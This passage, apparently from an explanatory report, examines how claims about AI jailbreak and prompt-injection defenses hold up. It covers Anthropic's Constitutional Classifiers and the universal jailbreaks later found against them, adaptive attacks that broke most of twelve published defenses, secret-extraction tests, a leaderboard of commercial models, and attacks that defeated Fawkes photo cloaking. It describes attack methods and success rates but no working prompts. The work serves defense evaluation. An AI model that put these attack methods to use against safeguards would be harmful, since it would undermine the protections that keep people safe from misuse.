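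VentureBeat put "blocks 95%" in its headline. Its article attributed the 4.4% result to the prototype and presented the bug bounty as a further test of the same system. It reported the 0.38% figure but not the prototype's excessive refusals. It did include the main limitation, quoting Anthropic's warning about universal jailbreaks at the end.

A newsletter item from DeepLearning.AI, *Anthropic develops robust defense against universal jailbreaks*, conflated the systems more completely. It credited one system with withstanding thousands of hours of human attacks and with "minimal increases in refusal rates and compute costs". Anthropic had not tested a system with both properties. The one that withstood human attacks for two months refused nearly half of ordinary traffic, and a 23.7% increase in computation is not minimal.

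MSPoweruser's headline, *You won't easily jailbreak Anthropic's Claude AI models anymore*, also wrongly implies that ordinary Claude users already had this protection. Anthropic was still writing about deploying it "in the future". The article describes the bug bounty and then gives the 4.4% figure as if it came from the same system. It leaves out Anthropic's limitations section, though it does remind readers that attackers keep finding new techniques.

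The headline of TechRadar's *Anthropic has a new security system it says can stop almost all AI jailbreaks* accurately paraphrases Anthropic, which had written that its system filters "the overwhelming majority of jailbreaks". The overstatement therefore began with the company, whose evidence for the updated version was a static test on one topic. The article understates the result of that test. It reports an "81.6% reduction", but the fall was 81.6 percentage points, or 95% in relative terms. It also quotes the paper's phrase "impractically high refusal rates" as though it described the attackers' prompts, which makes the prototype's main defect sound almost like a strength.

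Other outlets distinguished between the two systems. The Decoder (2025) explained that the initial version flagged too many innocent requests, said the improved version blocked more than 95% of the automated attacks, and reported all of Anthropic's main caveats. BGR's *Anthropic Dares You To Try To Jailbreak Claude AI* also described the two tests in the right order, but wrote that the system "prevents Claude from providing help with nefarious activities", a much broader claim than either test supports.

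The account with the most outside reporting, SecurityInfoWatch's *Anthropic has a new way to protect large language models against jailbreaks* (2025), is a reprint from MIT Technology Review. Its reporter interviewed Alex Robey, a jailbreak researcher who took part in the bug bounty and found that the prototype often refused basic, harmless questions about biology and chemistry. Another researcher, Yuekang Li, described a weakness that attackers exploited in Anthropic's public demo within days. Mrinank Sharma, who led the work at Anthropic, said, "We're not saying the system is bulletproof." The company's announcement quoted no outside researchers.

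Even this article contains an error in Anthropic's favor. It says that nobody got answers to more than five of the ten questions. That is true only if each report is counted separately and an answer must be as detailed as an unguarded model's. Anthropic required only half that detail when awarding prizes, and by that standard nine reports contained answers to more than six questions.

In a blog post on the day of the announcement, the software developer Simon Willison (2025) discussed only the human test and quoted the sentence that identifies the system as a prototype. He was disappointed that Anthropic had set a single universal jailbreak as the goal, because a method that worked on only some of the questions would also reveal "concerning gaps". The paper shows that such gaps were common. At the half-detail standard, more than 30 reports answered the easiest question and four answered the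 hardest.

Sharma and colleagues reply, in effect, that making a weapon takes many steps and an attacker without expertise needs help with nearly all of them. They model an attacker who has a 60% chance of getting a detailed answer at each step. The chance of getting detailed answers for all ten steps is 0.6^10, or about 0.6%. This is a good reason to worry most about universal jailbreaks, but the calculation assumes that the steps are independent and that the attacker has no other source of information, whereas someone who already knows eight of the ten steps needs only two answers.

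The definition of "universal" has also shifted. Sharma and colleagues define it as working on "the vast majority" of questions in a field, but bounty participants had to answer all ten. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026), which describes the successor system, cites the earlier paper for a definition that requires only "a majority". Under that definition, the nine reports that answered more than six questions would arguably have counted as universal.

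### The public demo

In a public demo from February 3 to 10, 2025, anyone could attack a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet protected by classifiers for chemical weapons content. The demo had eight questions, arranged as levels. Anthropic counted 339 participants, more than 300,000 chat interactions and about 3,700 hours of effort. Its results chart also shows 339 people passing the first level, which suggests that the participant count excludes those who did not pass it.

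Nobody passed all eight levels in the first five days, but four participants did on the sixth and seventh. Anthropic judged that one had a universal jailbreak and another had a borderline one that needed substantial changes for some questions. The other two got detailed answers to every question but had no method that met the contest's criteria. Anthropic paid the four a total of $55,000. It had announced the prizes only on the third day, so the extra effort they attracted may have contributed to the late successes.

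The demo's one universal jailbreak in 3,700 hours is not clearly a worse result than the bug bounty's none in an estimated 4,720 hours, the best estimate from Sharma and colleagues. If people found universal jailbreaks at random, once every 3,700 hours on average, a 4,720-hour test would still produce none about 28% of the time. The demo therefore gives little reason to think that its classifiers were weaker than the prototype. It does show that readers could have badly misjudged the bug bounty result if they took it to mean that no universal jailbreak existed.

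Anthropic gave two reasons why the demo was easier than real misuse. An automated grader told participants immediately whether an answer was detailed enough, while a criminal would have to test the instructions by following them. Anthropic also left the classifiers unchanged all week, whereas with a real product it could watch for users who repeatedly set them off and fix weaknesses as they appeared.

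Both reasons are sound for an attacker without scientific training, but a chemist could judge many answers without a grader, and a real attacker has more than a week. Anthropic found that rerunning the grader would have changed only 0.26% of its decisions.

### How far the correction traveled

Anthropic added the demo results to its original post on February 13, with a dated change log, and named the winners five days later. The correction was prompt and detailed, but the summary at the top of the page still mentions only the thousands of hours the prototype withstood.

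The Decoder had updated its article even sooner, with a new headline and opening reporting that someone had passed every level within six days. It also quoted Jan Leike of Anthropic, who had written on February 9 that "a universal jailbreak has yet to be found". That was Anthropic's position at the time, but The Decoder did not add the February 13 announcement, so it still tells readers of the corrected article that nobody found a universal jailbreak.

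Other pages omit the demo's outcome. A September 2026 copy of BGR's article still invites readers to try the demo and doesn't mention how it ended. A May 2026 copy of a page on the aggregator NeuronFeed repeats the 95%, the 183 participants and the absence of a universal jailbreak, but doesn't mention the demo. The page is undated, so its writer may have worked from the announcement before Anthropic updated it. In *Protecting LLMs from Jailbreaks*, a later article in the magazine Communications of the ACM, the writer reports that the defense "produced successful results" and omits the successful attacks, but repeats Sharma's remark that it isn't bulletproof.

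Not every site that rewrites company material leaves this out. One unsigned summary page, also called *Constitutional Classifiers*, reports the four successful participants and the universal jailbreak directly below the 4.4% figure. A writer could find both details by reading the updated post to the end.

### The successor and later tests

Anthropic kept testing the classifiers and began to use them in its products. In May 2025, it moved its bounty participants to the classifiers on a new model, Claude Opus 4, according to an update to *Testing our safety defenses with a new bug bounty program*. In September, it disclosed in *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) that American and British government testers had found several universal jailbreaks, one of which led the company to redesign the system instead of patching it. The testers had resources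 that an ordinary attacker lacks, including unprotected versions of the models, internal documents and the classifiers' scores.

Cunningham and colleagues then published Constitutional Classifiers++ in January 2026. In the older design, neither classifier read a reply together with the question that prompted it, and a harmful reply can look harmless on its own. The new design has a single classifier that reads both. To save computation, a probe that inspects the model's internal activity first screens all exchanges and passes only about 5.5% of them to the classifier.

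Cunningham and colleagues tested the older design, two intermediate versions and the final system. They counted a "high-risk vulnerability" whenever an attack got answers to more than five of eight questions, each at least half as detailed as an unguarded model's.

| System | Attempts | High-risk vulnerabilities | Per 100,000 attempts | Traffic refused | Computation for the defense (older design = 100) |
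|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Older design | 695,000 | 13 | 1.9 | 0.073% | 100 |
| One classifier for questions and replies | 226,000 | 2 | 0.9 | 0.038% | 150 |
| Two classifiers in stages | 569,000 | 5 | 0.9 | 0.036% | 27.8 |
| Final system, with probe | 198,000 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.050% | 3.5 |

The saving in computation is large and easy to verify. The gain in robustness is less certain because the counts are small. If the final system had been exactly as weak as the older design, 198,000 attempts would have found 3.7 high-risk vulnerabilities on average, but there would still have been about a 12% chance of finding one or none.

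The evidence on universal jailbreaks is weaker still. Testers found four in the older design, after an average of 27 hours of work on each, and none in the final system. Even if the final system had universal jailbreaks that testers found at the older rate, they would have found none in 198,000 attempts about a third of the time. These estimates are rough because they treat the attempts as independent and the groups of testers as equally skilled, but they don't give much reason to believe that the final system has no universal jailbreak.

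Anthropic's post about the new system, *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, omits some of these details. It says that the earlier classifiers "came close" to preventing universal jailbreaks and that a bug bounty program had found one. The original bounty found none, the public demo found one, and the new paper reports four more, besides those the government testers found. The post also says that nobody has yet found a universal jailbreak of the final system. It doesn't mention the paper's footnote that experts outside the bounty, using automated tools and substantial effort, had found universal jailbreaks of the version with two classifiers in stages.

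The post describes the final system's 0.05% refusal rate as "an 87% drop from the original classifiers system", based on the 0.38% figure from February 2025. The drop is about 32% when compared with the 0.073% that Cunningham and colleagues measured for the older design they retested. The 0.05% comes from what they call a shadow deployment, which normally means that a system scores real traffic without blocking anything.

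In February 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute reported in *Boundary Point Jailbreaking* that an automated attack had produced universal jailbreaks against Constitutional Classifiers. Anthropic confirmed that the result would have met its bounty's standard, although the attack had taken months of research to develop. The institute's post doesn't mention the ++ version, so it doesn't directly contradict Anthropic's claim about that system. Anthropic has since made a similar claim for a newer model, Claude Mythos, as Willison noted in June 2026.

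### Broken, or costlier to attack

Calling the classifiers "broken" correctly rebuts the claim that they prevent universal jailbreaks, but it is misleading about their whole record. Most of the 12 published defenses that Nasr and colleagues retested collapsed under adaptive attacks. The classifiers did not collapse in a comparable way during the demo, where the one universal jailbreak took thousands of hours of combined effort.

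There is better evidence that attacks became harder. The UK AI Security Institute's *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report* compares two leading models released six months apart. The institute's experts needed about 40 times as long to find a universal jailbreak for biological misuse in the better-protected model, but they succeeded against every system they tested. Davies (2025), in *State of Jailbreaks*, describes an increase from 10 minutes to 7 hours for some models. The institute doesn't name the two models, so nobody can attribute the increase to Anthropic's classifiers from these figures alone.

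A successful jailbreak can also make the model less useful. Cunningham and colleagues had Claude Opus 4 answer difficult science questions under two attacks of the kind that had got past the older classifiers. Its accuracy fell from 74% to 32% with one attack and to 49% with the other. An attacker would get more wrong answers and might not recognize them. However, the researchers warn that the difference between the two results suggests other attacks might reduce accuracy less.

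Constitutional Classifiers are an unusual case because Anthropic could afford to pay hundreds of attackers and itself published most of the evidence against its early claims. A defense from a small university group may never face such tests, leaving reporters with no failures to add to their first stories. The case shows that later accounts can omit a correct, public update, but not how often this happens.

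A defense can add hours to the work of finding a universal jailbreak, but the person who discovers it does most of that work once, and anyone who receives a copy can use it in minutes. How much protection the extra hours provide therefore depends on how soon the developer notices the jailbreak and repairs the weakness. Neither the bug bounty nor the demo measured that response time.

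## Retests of published defenses by stronger attackers

Most researchers who develop defenses lack Anthropic's budget for outside attackers, so they test their own work and publish it. A stronger test follows only if other researchers decide to run one. Published retests usually report breaking the defense, but the retesters choose which defenses to attack and how much help to give the attacker.

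### From image classifiers to chatbots

Three retests of defenses for image classifiers showed that published defenses often fail against stronger attacks. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected* (2017), Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner bypassed ten methods for detecting images altered by an attacker. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018), Anish Athalye, Carlini and Wagner studied nine defenses from one leading conference. Seven relied on disrupting standard attack programs, and the researchers broke six of those completely and one partly. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020), Florian Tramèr and colleagues broke thirteen more, although the developers of those defenses had tried to test them with adaptive attacks, which are tailored to a specific defense.

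Adversarial training, the method behind CSIRO's "vaccine", has held up better when the developer searches for the most damaging alterations during training. Nasr and colleagues write that this version gives meaningful robustness, but only against the kinds of alteration used in training.

They also argue that researchers who moved to language models stopped using adaptive tests, and now test defenses less well than image researchers did a decade ago. Many reuse a fixed list of known attacks, and others run a general-purpose attack program without adjusting it to the defense.

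### Twelve defenses for language models

Nasr and colleagues retested 12 published defenses that use a wide range of techniques. Spotlighting, Prompt Sandwiching and RPO change the text around a request, for example by marking the parts that the model should trust or by repeating the user's task. Circuit Breakers, StruQ and MetaSecAlign retrain the model on examples of attacks. Protect AI's detector, PromptGuard, PIGuard and Google's Model Armor are filters. Data Sentinel and MELON run a check that the attacker isn't supposed to know about.

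The team used four kinds of attack. The first used the model's internal calculations to improve an attack step by step. In the second, a language model learned to write attacks by being rewarded for success. In the third, a language model rewrote the most promising earlier attempts, with up to 800 queries per test case. The fourth was a public contest with more than 500 participants and $20,000 in prizes. The team didn't use all four against any single defense, because it picked the attacks it thought most likely to work against each defense.

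The reward-trained attacker succeeded in 98% of cases against RPO and 100% against both Circuit Breakers and StruQ. The table lists results for the other nine defenses.

| Defense | Earlier or fixed-attack result | Who measured it | Result of the adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| MetaSecAlign | 2% | Inventors | 96% |
| Data Sentinel | Missed almost no attacks | Inventors | Failed in every case |
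| Spotlighting | 28% | Retesters | 99% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | 21% | Retesters | 95% |
| PromptGuard | 26% | Retesters | 94% |
| Protect AI | 15% | Retesters | 90% |
| Model Armor | 28% | Retesters | 90% |
| MELON | 0% | Retesters | 89% |
| PIGuard | 0% | Retesters | 71% |
| No defense | 30% | Retesters | 100% |

Each percentage is the share of test cases in which an injection got an agent to carry out the attacker's task. In every row the retesters measured, the agent ran on Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and the attacker rewrote earlier attempts. The test set contained 80 cases of simulated office and travel work, but for Protect AI the retesters left out some that could not succeed for technical reasons.

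The inventors of Data Sentinel had tested it with adaptive attacks, so readers can't tell from the word "adaptive" in a paper whether the attacker was strong. Nasr and colleagues warn against ranking the 12 defenses by these results, because the team followed each original paper's procedure and the test sets differ.

Several of the defenses barely reduced the success rate of even the fixed attack on Gemini, which was 30% with no defense, 28% with Spotlighting or Model Armor and 26% with PromptGuard. On OpenAI's GPT-5 Mini, the same attack never succeeded, with or without a defense. Anyone who tested only on GPT-5 Mini could have reported a perfect score for a defense that did nothing. A reporter who reads that a defense "let through 0% of attacks" therefore needs to ask how many attacks succeeded without it.

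### Where the defenses helped

The summary "above 90% for most" leaves out some results that favor the defenses. On GPT-5 Mini, the adaptive attack succeeded in 75% of cases with no defense, but in 56% with Model Armor, 49% with PIGuard and 47% with Spotlighting. Nasr and colleagues write that defenses such as Spotlighting "offer no robustness improvement beyond the undefended model", but a fall from 75% to 47% over 80 cases is too large to put down to chance. They believe that a bigger budget would raise the success rates on GPT-5 Mini. They may be right, but that would mean the defense had increased the budget an attack needs.

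Some defenses did increase the number of queries an attack needed. Successful attacks on Gemini took a median of 13 queries with no defense, 14 with Spotlighting and 46 with PIGuard. But PIGuard also reduced the share of ordinary tasks the agent completed from 74% to 39%, although the paper that introduced it is subtitled *Prompt Injection Guardrail via Mitigating Overdefense for Free*.

MELON's title, which calls it a "Provable Defense", also claims more than the retest supports. On the open model Llama 3.3, the attack succeeded in 76% of cases when the attacker did not know how MELON worked and in 95% when the attacker did. A proof holds only under its assumptions, which a title has no room to list. Later papers still cite the original title, so the word "provable" keeps appearing after the defense was broken.

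The contest results depend heavily on whether people are counted as a group or individually. Across the 29 scenarios that both people and the attack program attempted, people broke all 29 and the program broke 69%. But a scenario counted as broken if any participant succeeded, and there were often hundreds of participants. Of the three who tried all 29 scenarios, the best broke 75% and the other two did worse than the program.

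The results of the same contest look very different when counted by attempt. At most 2.4% of submissions against MELON succeeded on any of the six models. "Hackers beat every defense" and "MELON stops 97% of attacks" would both be defensible headlines, but each would mislead a reader who saw only that one.

On some models, a larger share of submissions succeeded with Spotlighting, PromptGuard or Protect AI than with no defense. On Gemini 2.5 Flash, the share was about 44% with Spotlighting and 29% without it. This is weak evidence that the defense did harm, since participants may have used what they learned from one version against the other.

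### Retests in 2026

Later retests confirm that inventors' own tests can be far too optimistic, but they also show that how badly a defense fails depends heavily on who retests it. In *Revisiting JBShield*, Derya and Sunar (2026) tested a defense that flags a prompt when two warning signs in the model's internal activity are both strong. Its inventors had reported an attack success rate of 0% on Llama 3, even for attacks they had adjusted to the defense.

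Derya and Sunar's first attacks on JBShield seemed to confirm that the defense works, with success rates between 1% and 6.1%. They then redesigned the attack twice and reached an average success rate of 46.2% across five configurations, with a maximum of 53.4%. If they had stopped after the first design, they could have published an independent confirmation of the defense.

The maximum is a share of only the 88 test prompts for which the attack program produced a candidate. As a share of all 100 test prompts, it is 47%. JBShield's second stage is meant to correct the model's behavior, and the attack succeeded against it up to 30.7% of the time. The attacker had full access to the model and the defense's settings, which a user of a commercial chatbot would not have.

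Derya and Sunar also propose a defense. Their own best adaptive attack on it succeeded only 7% of the time and took 13 times as much computation. JBShield had an even better record in its developers' tests, but it did worse when someone else tested it.

*Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) retested seven of the 12 defenses that Nasr and colleagues had broken. It compared the most successful fixed attack on each defense with the most successful adaptive one. On Qwen3-4B, a small open model, the average success rate was 21.7% for the fixed attacks and 41.8% for the adaptive ones. On Llama 3.1 the gap was only 11.5 percentage points.

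These figures aren't directly comparable because He and colleagues ran the fixed attacks on 420 cases but, to save computation, ran the adaptive ones on only 40. They chose the 40 from cases in which a fixed attack had already succeeded against the undefended model. Fixed attacks would probably have done better on those 40 too, so some of the gap comes from the choice of cases, but nobody can tell how much.

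Even on these easier cases, the average success rate of adaptive attacks was less than half the 90%-plus rate that Nasr and colleagues reported for most defenses, although one of the six adaptive attack programs used their settings. The two studies do not contradict each other, because their target models and test cases differed, but a reporter should not treat 90% as the usual result of a retest. The study by He and colleagues also includes a rival defense, which kept the success rate of every adaptive attack below 10% in their own tests.

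In a third retest, one defense seemed unbreakable. In *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models*, Deep, Emmons and colleagues (2026) gave a chatbot three secret codes and had an automated attacker try to extract them, learning from each reply. They compared eight defensive setups with an undefended chatbot. They scored leaks from 0 to 1, with 0.3 for each secret and smaller amounts for the chatbot's name or parts of its instructions.

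After 250 attacks on each setup, only the undefended chatbot had revealed everything. When Deep and colleagues continued the attacks, five of the defenses reached a leakage score of 0.9 or more, the first after about 390 attacks and the last after about 2,770. One of the five would have looked almost perfect in a short test, because it had leaked in only 0.4% of the early rounds, with a worst score of 0.05.

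The two setups with an output filter leaked nothing in 15,000 attacks. The filter is ordinary code that blocks any reply containing text from the chatbot's secret instructions. Deep and colleagues conclude that the filter was the only defense that held, and that developers should enforce security outside the model.

Deep and colleagues' scoring program looked for the exact text of the secrets and instructions, as their filter did. The filter therefore blocked almost exactly the replies that would have counted as leaks, so a score at or near zero was nearly certain before the test began. Blocking exact copies is useful, but the result doesn't show that the secrets were safe because, as Deep and colleagues acknowledge, a reworded or encoded secret could escape both the filter and the scoring.

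The abstract also overstates the failures of the other defenses, claiming that every defense relying on the model to protect itself "eventually broke". But when Deep and colleagues combined all the defenses except the output filter, 23 of 5,000 attacks leaked something, and the worst score was 0.1, too low to include even one secret. Six of the seven researchers are from Swept AI, a security testing company, and the abstract recommends the company's tools by name.

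### Safeguards that held

The strongest evidence against the view that defenses generally fail comes from commercial models. *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026), published in July 2026 by the nonprofit FAR.AI, compared four of them using 1,500 jailbreaks built from 67 common techniques. For 1,000 of the jailbreaks, the techniques were combined at random, and an experienced attacker chose the combinations for the other 500. A jailbreak counted as universal if it got usable answers to at least 75% of the harmful questions in one of five fields: chemical weapons, biological weapons, radiological and nuclear weapons, explosive weapons, and cyberattacks.

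| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random ones | Among 500 chosen by an expert | Estimated cost of finding one at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | More than $14,000 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | More than $14,000 |

All four models faced the same attacks with different results, so a developer can evidently stop many attacks that still work on a competitor's model. Timm and colleagues credit more than a year of work on several layers of protection, including Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers.

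But the test used only fixed attacks. Timm and colleagues left out attacks that search for a weakness in a particular model because these required too many resources to run at this scale, and they note that such attacks can work where fixed ones stop making progress. FAR.AI had seen this happen a year earlier. According to its *model evaluation* page, conventional attacks had a 0% success rate against a defense with several layers of filters, but a new attack that targeted the layers one by one succeeded 71% of the time.

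Despite the zeros, the test may also have missed some fixed jailbreaks. The 67 techniques can form more than 100 million combinations. If 0.3% of these were universal jailbreaks of Fable 5, a random sample of 1,000 would contain none about 5% of the time (0.997^1000). The random test therefore cannot rule out some 300,000 working combinations, though the expert's failure to find one makes that number less likely.

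The automated grader may also have missed some successes. In a check against human judgments, it missed 23.6% of true jailbreaks and counted 2.3% of failures as successes. If those errors were spread evenly, a jailbreak would have to work on about 98% of questions before the grader recorded a 75% success rate. The hundreds of universal jailbreaks of Grok and Gemini suggest that the grader missed less when an attack worked well. Timm and colleagues reasonably argue that its errors don't change the ranking, but missed successes could more easily change a count of zero.

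FAR.AI's announcement, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), warns that the two clean results are not "a certificate of safety" and that FAR.AI held some attacks back. It doesn't mention the most important limitation, which is that FAR.AI left out adaptive attacks altogether.

The announcement also exaggerates Grok's weakness. FAR.AI writes that $58 was enough to develop an attack that worked "across every domain we tested". In the technical report, $58 is the average cost of finding a jailbreak that is universal in at least one field, and jailbreaks found at random tended to work in only one. In biology, not even one of the expert's 500 attacks was a universal jailbreak of Grok 4.5. A journalist who relied on the announcement would have repeated the error.

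*Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (Franco, 2026) tested three Claude models with 7,826 harmful requests. Fixed templates succeeded in at most 0.2% of attempts against Opus 4.8 and Fable 5. An adaptive attack program, which learned from the model's replies, succeeded on 8.5% of requests to Opus 4.8, 5.0% to Fable 5 and 8.8% to the newer Fable 5.1.

The program searched only briefly for each request, so a more persistent attacker would probably do better. Still, these rates are a small fraction of those that Nasr and colleagues found for most published defenses. Franco concludes that even the best models "remain reliably breakable", which is an odd description of models that withstood the attack on more than nine requests in ten. It fits better if the attacker would accept any harmful answer, since the attacks together produced hundreds for each model.

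Franco's results also show why a news story should name the exact version of a model, since a good result for one version is weak evidence about the next. When Franco combined the two kinds of attack that all three models faced, the success rate was 2.7% for Fable 5 and 8.2% for its successor, Fable 5.1. Franco used a newer language model to write the attacks on Fable 5.1, which may explain some of the increase.

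Fixed attacks can also hide large differences between companies' models. *aiXamine* (2026), a set of safety tests, scores resistance to jailbreaks from 0 to 100. On one set of fixed attacks, Claude 4.5 scored 99.5 and Gemini 3 scored 94.9. Against an adaptive attack, Claude scored 96 and Gemini scored 20.

The UK AI Security Institute found that one model took about 40 times as long to jailbreak as another released six months earlier. Davies, who works there, says the team broke the earlier model quickly because it already knew a public attack that worked. The time for the later model included looking for a new attack, so the ratio partly reflects the lack of a ready-made one. But the team's methods also keep improving, and the same people using their older methods might have needed even longer for the later model.

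Davies also reports that one model resisted jailbreaks for biological misuse for about five hours, but the team jailbroke it in about 10 minutes on other harmful topics. "Takes hours to jailbreak" would be true only of that model's biology safeguards. Companies had focused on a narrow set of dangers, and Davies attributes most of the progress to this kind of targeted investment. In a contest the institute ran with Gray Swan, a measure of model capability explained only about 10% of the variation in robustness.

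### Which defenses researchers choose to retest

None of these studies gives the share of publicized defenses that other researchers later broke, because none began with a list of publicized defenses. Suppose newspapers had covered 100 defenses, and retesters had picked 12 and broken them all. The true share of breakable defenses could be anywhere from 12% to 100%. If the retesters had picked the 12 at random, we could say with some confidence that most of the 100 were breakable, but retesters don't choose defenses at random.

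Nasr and colleagues wanted to test a variety of defense techniques, but they left out designs such as CaMeL, in which an agent plans its actions before it reads any untrusted material. They explain in an appendix that their attack was bound to fail against these designs in most of the chosen scenarios, and that such designs suit only some tasks and make agents less useful. Five of the 14 researchers had helped to write the CaMeL paper, so they knew its strengths and limits well.

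The omission makes the result look more uniform than it might have been. If the retesters had included the three designs they named and failed to break them, the result would have been 12 of 15 instead of 12 of 12. He and colleagues left out the same designs. A reader who learns only that all 12 defenses failed could easily conclude that nothing works against prompt injection, even though the retesters left out the designs most likely to withstand their attack.

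Publication adds to the problem because a researcher who breaks a well-known defense has much more to report than one who tries and fails. Retesters may also benefit from breaking a defense in other ways. Derya and Sunar, and He and colleagues, each used the failures they found to introduce a defense of their own, and Deep and colleagues recommended a company's product. This doesn't make their measurements wrong, but it gives them a reason to look harder for weaknesses in other people's work than in their own.

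Researchers who retest defenses also tend to assume a threat model that favors the attacker. Nasr and colleagues gave their reward-trained attacker a description of each defense from the original paper, and when they tested filters, they gave the attack program the filter's suspicion score for each attempt. These assumptions are reasonable because a secret design may leak and a determined attacker may have plenty of time. But a 90% success rate under these conditions does not mean that 90% of real attacks would succeed. Nasr and colleagues still recommend filters as a "useful—but limited" protection because filters stop some unskilled attackers.

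The choice of which defenses to retest could also make publicized defenses look better than they are. Retesters prefer defenses that other researchers already know and whose code they can run. A university may send out a press release about a defense that no specialist ever tests. That defense could be weaker than the retested ones and still have no reported breaks, because nobody tried to break it.

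These retests are more useful for judging a single new claim than for estimating how often defenses fail. Many defenses that did extremely well in their inventors' tests later failed badly, and they used very different techniques, so good results against fixed attacks deserve little weight on their own. A reporter who finds no retest can accurately write that nobody outside the team has tested the defense, without claiming that it is safe or that it will break. To estimate the overall failure rate, researchers would have to list every defense that universities and companies announced in a given year, attack each with the same budget, and publish both the failed and successful attacks.

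## Protection tools offered directly to the public

The defenses described so far protect an AI model from attackers. Three free tools from the University of Chicago are meant to protect people from AI systems, so the attacker is whoever trains the system. Fawkes alters photographs so that facial recognition systems learn the wrong face. Glaze and Nightshade alter artwork to hinder image generators that imitate it or train on it. If a tool fails, the people who read about it and relied on it bear the harm.

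### How Fawkes works

Companies such as Clearview AI copy billions of photos from the web to build systems that can name a stranger from a snapshot. Shan, Wenger and colleagues (2020), in *Fawkes*, propose that people alter their photos before posting them. The alteration, or "cloak", is hard for a person to see but greatly changes the features a model extracts from the photo, the numbers it uses to tell faces apart. In simplified notation, Φ(x) stands for the features of the user's photo x, and t is a photo of someone who looks very different. The program searches for the change δ that

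minimizes the distance between Φ(x + δ) and Φ(t), while keeping δ below a limit on visible change.

A system that trains on the cloaked photos associates the user's name with the wrong features. When a street camera later records the user's real face, the system should misidentify the user as somebody else.

Shan and colleagues measured protection as the share of new, unaltered photos of the user that a system failed to identify. Their abstract reports at least 95% protection regardless of how the tracker trains its model, and 100% against commercial services from Microsoft, Amazon and the Chinese company behind Face++. The 100% figure comes from 82 photos of one of the researchers, with 50 used to train the services and 32 to test them. The paper also reports weaker results.

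| Test | Protection |
|---|---|
| Commercial services, stronger cloak | 100% on all three |
| Commercial services, ordinary cloak | Microsoft 100%, Amazon 34%, Face++ 0% |
| A model trained to be very resistant to altered images | 64%, or 100% with a more visible cloak |
| More than 15% of the user's training photos unaltered | Below 39% |

The abstract also says that Fawkes can keep protection above 80% when unaltered photos leak. It omits that the user would need a second account with specially altered photos of someone else.

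### What the university and reporters said

The University of Chicago's release *A new tool to protect yourself against facial recognition software* describes Fawkes as "nearly 100 percent effective" against models from Amazon, Microsoft and others. It does not mention that the commercial test involved one person. Shawn Shan, who co-led the project, says in the release that Fawkes remains successful when cloaked photos outnumber uncloaked ones. But according to the Fawkes paper, a system would probably recognize someone with 80 cloaked photos and 20 uncloaked ones more than 60% of the time.

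The release does include caveats. Emily Wenger, the other co-leader, says the team is under no delusion that Fawkes will solve all privacy violations. The release also says Fawkes can't disrupt models already trained on unaltered photos.

The fullest early news account, ABS-CBN News' *This tool could protect your photos from facial recognition*, is a reprint of a New York Times report from August 2020 and is more cautious than the release. Clearview's chief executive, Hoan Ton-That, told the reporter that Fawkes did not interfere with his system and that cloaked photos could even help improve it. Ton-That had an obvious interest in saying this, but the report also quotes Joseph Atick, a pioneer of facial recognition who had come to regret its effects and was "highly skeptical" that Fawkes was a solution. The reporter tried the tool on family photos. Facebook failed to recognize her in the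 cloaked version, but she looked "ghoulish" in it, and she explained that Fawkes was not designed to prevent Facebook's kind of recognition.

Other headlines had no such caveats, including PetaPixel's *This ‘Cloaking’ Algorithm Breaks Facial Recognition by Making Tiny Edits* (2020) and The Week's *This AI privacy tool protects your selfies*. Tepper (2020), in *UChicago Researchers Made a Photo-Editing Tool That Hides Your Identity*, wrote that the tool was protecting people's identities "from illegal data miners". All three omit the main condition for this protection, which is that a system must learn the user's face mostly from cloaked photos.

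Ben Zhao, one of the professors behind Fawkes, replied to Ton-That in the university's release, which appeared after the Times report. He said that training on cloaked photos "does not work against a poisoning attack", because Clearview would not know which photos were cloaked. (A poisoning attack corrupts the data a model learns from.) Researchers tested this claim the following year.

### The retest of Fawkes

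In *Data Poisoning Won't Save You From Facial Recognition*, Radiya-Dixit, Hong and colleagues (2021) tested two versions of Fawkes and a rival tool, LowKey, on photos of 530 celebrities. They treated 20 of the celebrities, one at a time, as a user who cloaks all their training photos. The tools partly worked against a standard model, which misidentified 55% to 77% of new photos of protected users, compared with 8% for unprotected users.

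The protection disappeared when Radiya-Dixit and colleagues trained the model on cloaked photos. It then recognized the tools' users at least as well as it recognized the average person. Zhao's argument failed because the tools are public, so a company can cloak photos itself and know which ones it has altered. The researchers also trained a detector that caught 99.8% of cloaked photos, and 99.8% of the photos it flagged were cloaked.

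A company could defeat Fawkes without knowing about it. The original version had a substantial effect on only one of the seven models in the main test, the one its developers had designed it to fool. They released version 1.0 in April 2021, which would "significantly improve the protection", according to the change list in Softpedia's *What's new in Fawkes 1.0* (2023). It did so against several established models, one of which misidentified every photo. But it failed against MagFace, which other researchers had published a month before the update.

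These tests used curated photos and research models, so they don't show how well Clearview's own system would have done. The researchers also assumed that users had cloaked every photo a company could find, which favored Fawkes. When they added a single uncloaked photo, protection fell sharply.

### Why a published image cannot be protected again

When testers found a universal jailbreak of Anthropic's classifiers, Anthropic could repair them and use the new version for every later request. Fawkes's developers could not do the same for photos already online, because once a company has copied a photo, the cloak on that copy never changes. The company can keep the copy until a better model is available.

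A cloak therefore has to fool every model that anyone builds for as long as the user's face stays recognizable. Radiya-Dixit and colleagues cite evidence that a system trained on photos of a person at 20 can reliably recognize the same person at 30. Suppose there is a 20% chance each year that somebody develops a model that defeats a particular cloak. The cloak then has only an 11% chance of surviving ten years (0.8^10).

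An update can't make up for the old photos either. Version 1.0 had completely defeated one model, but when half of a user's photos had the original cloak and half had the version 1.0 cloak, that model misidentified only 6% of new photos, because it could learn the user's face from the older half. Radiya-Dixit and colleagues therefore reject the common description of cloaking as an arms race. In an arms race each side can respond to the other's last move, but the user has to move first and can't take the move back.

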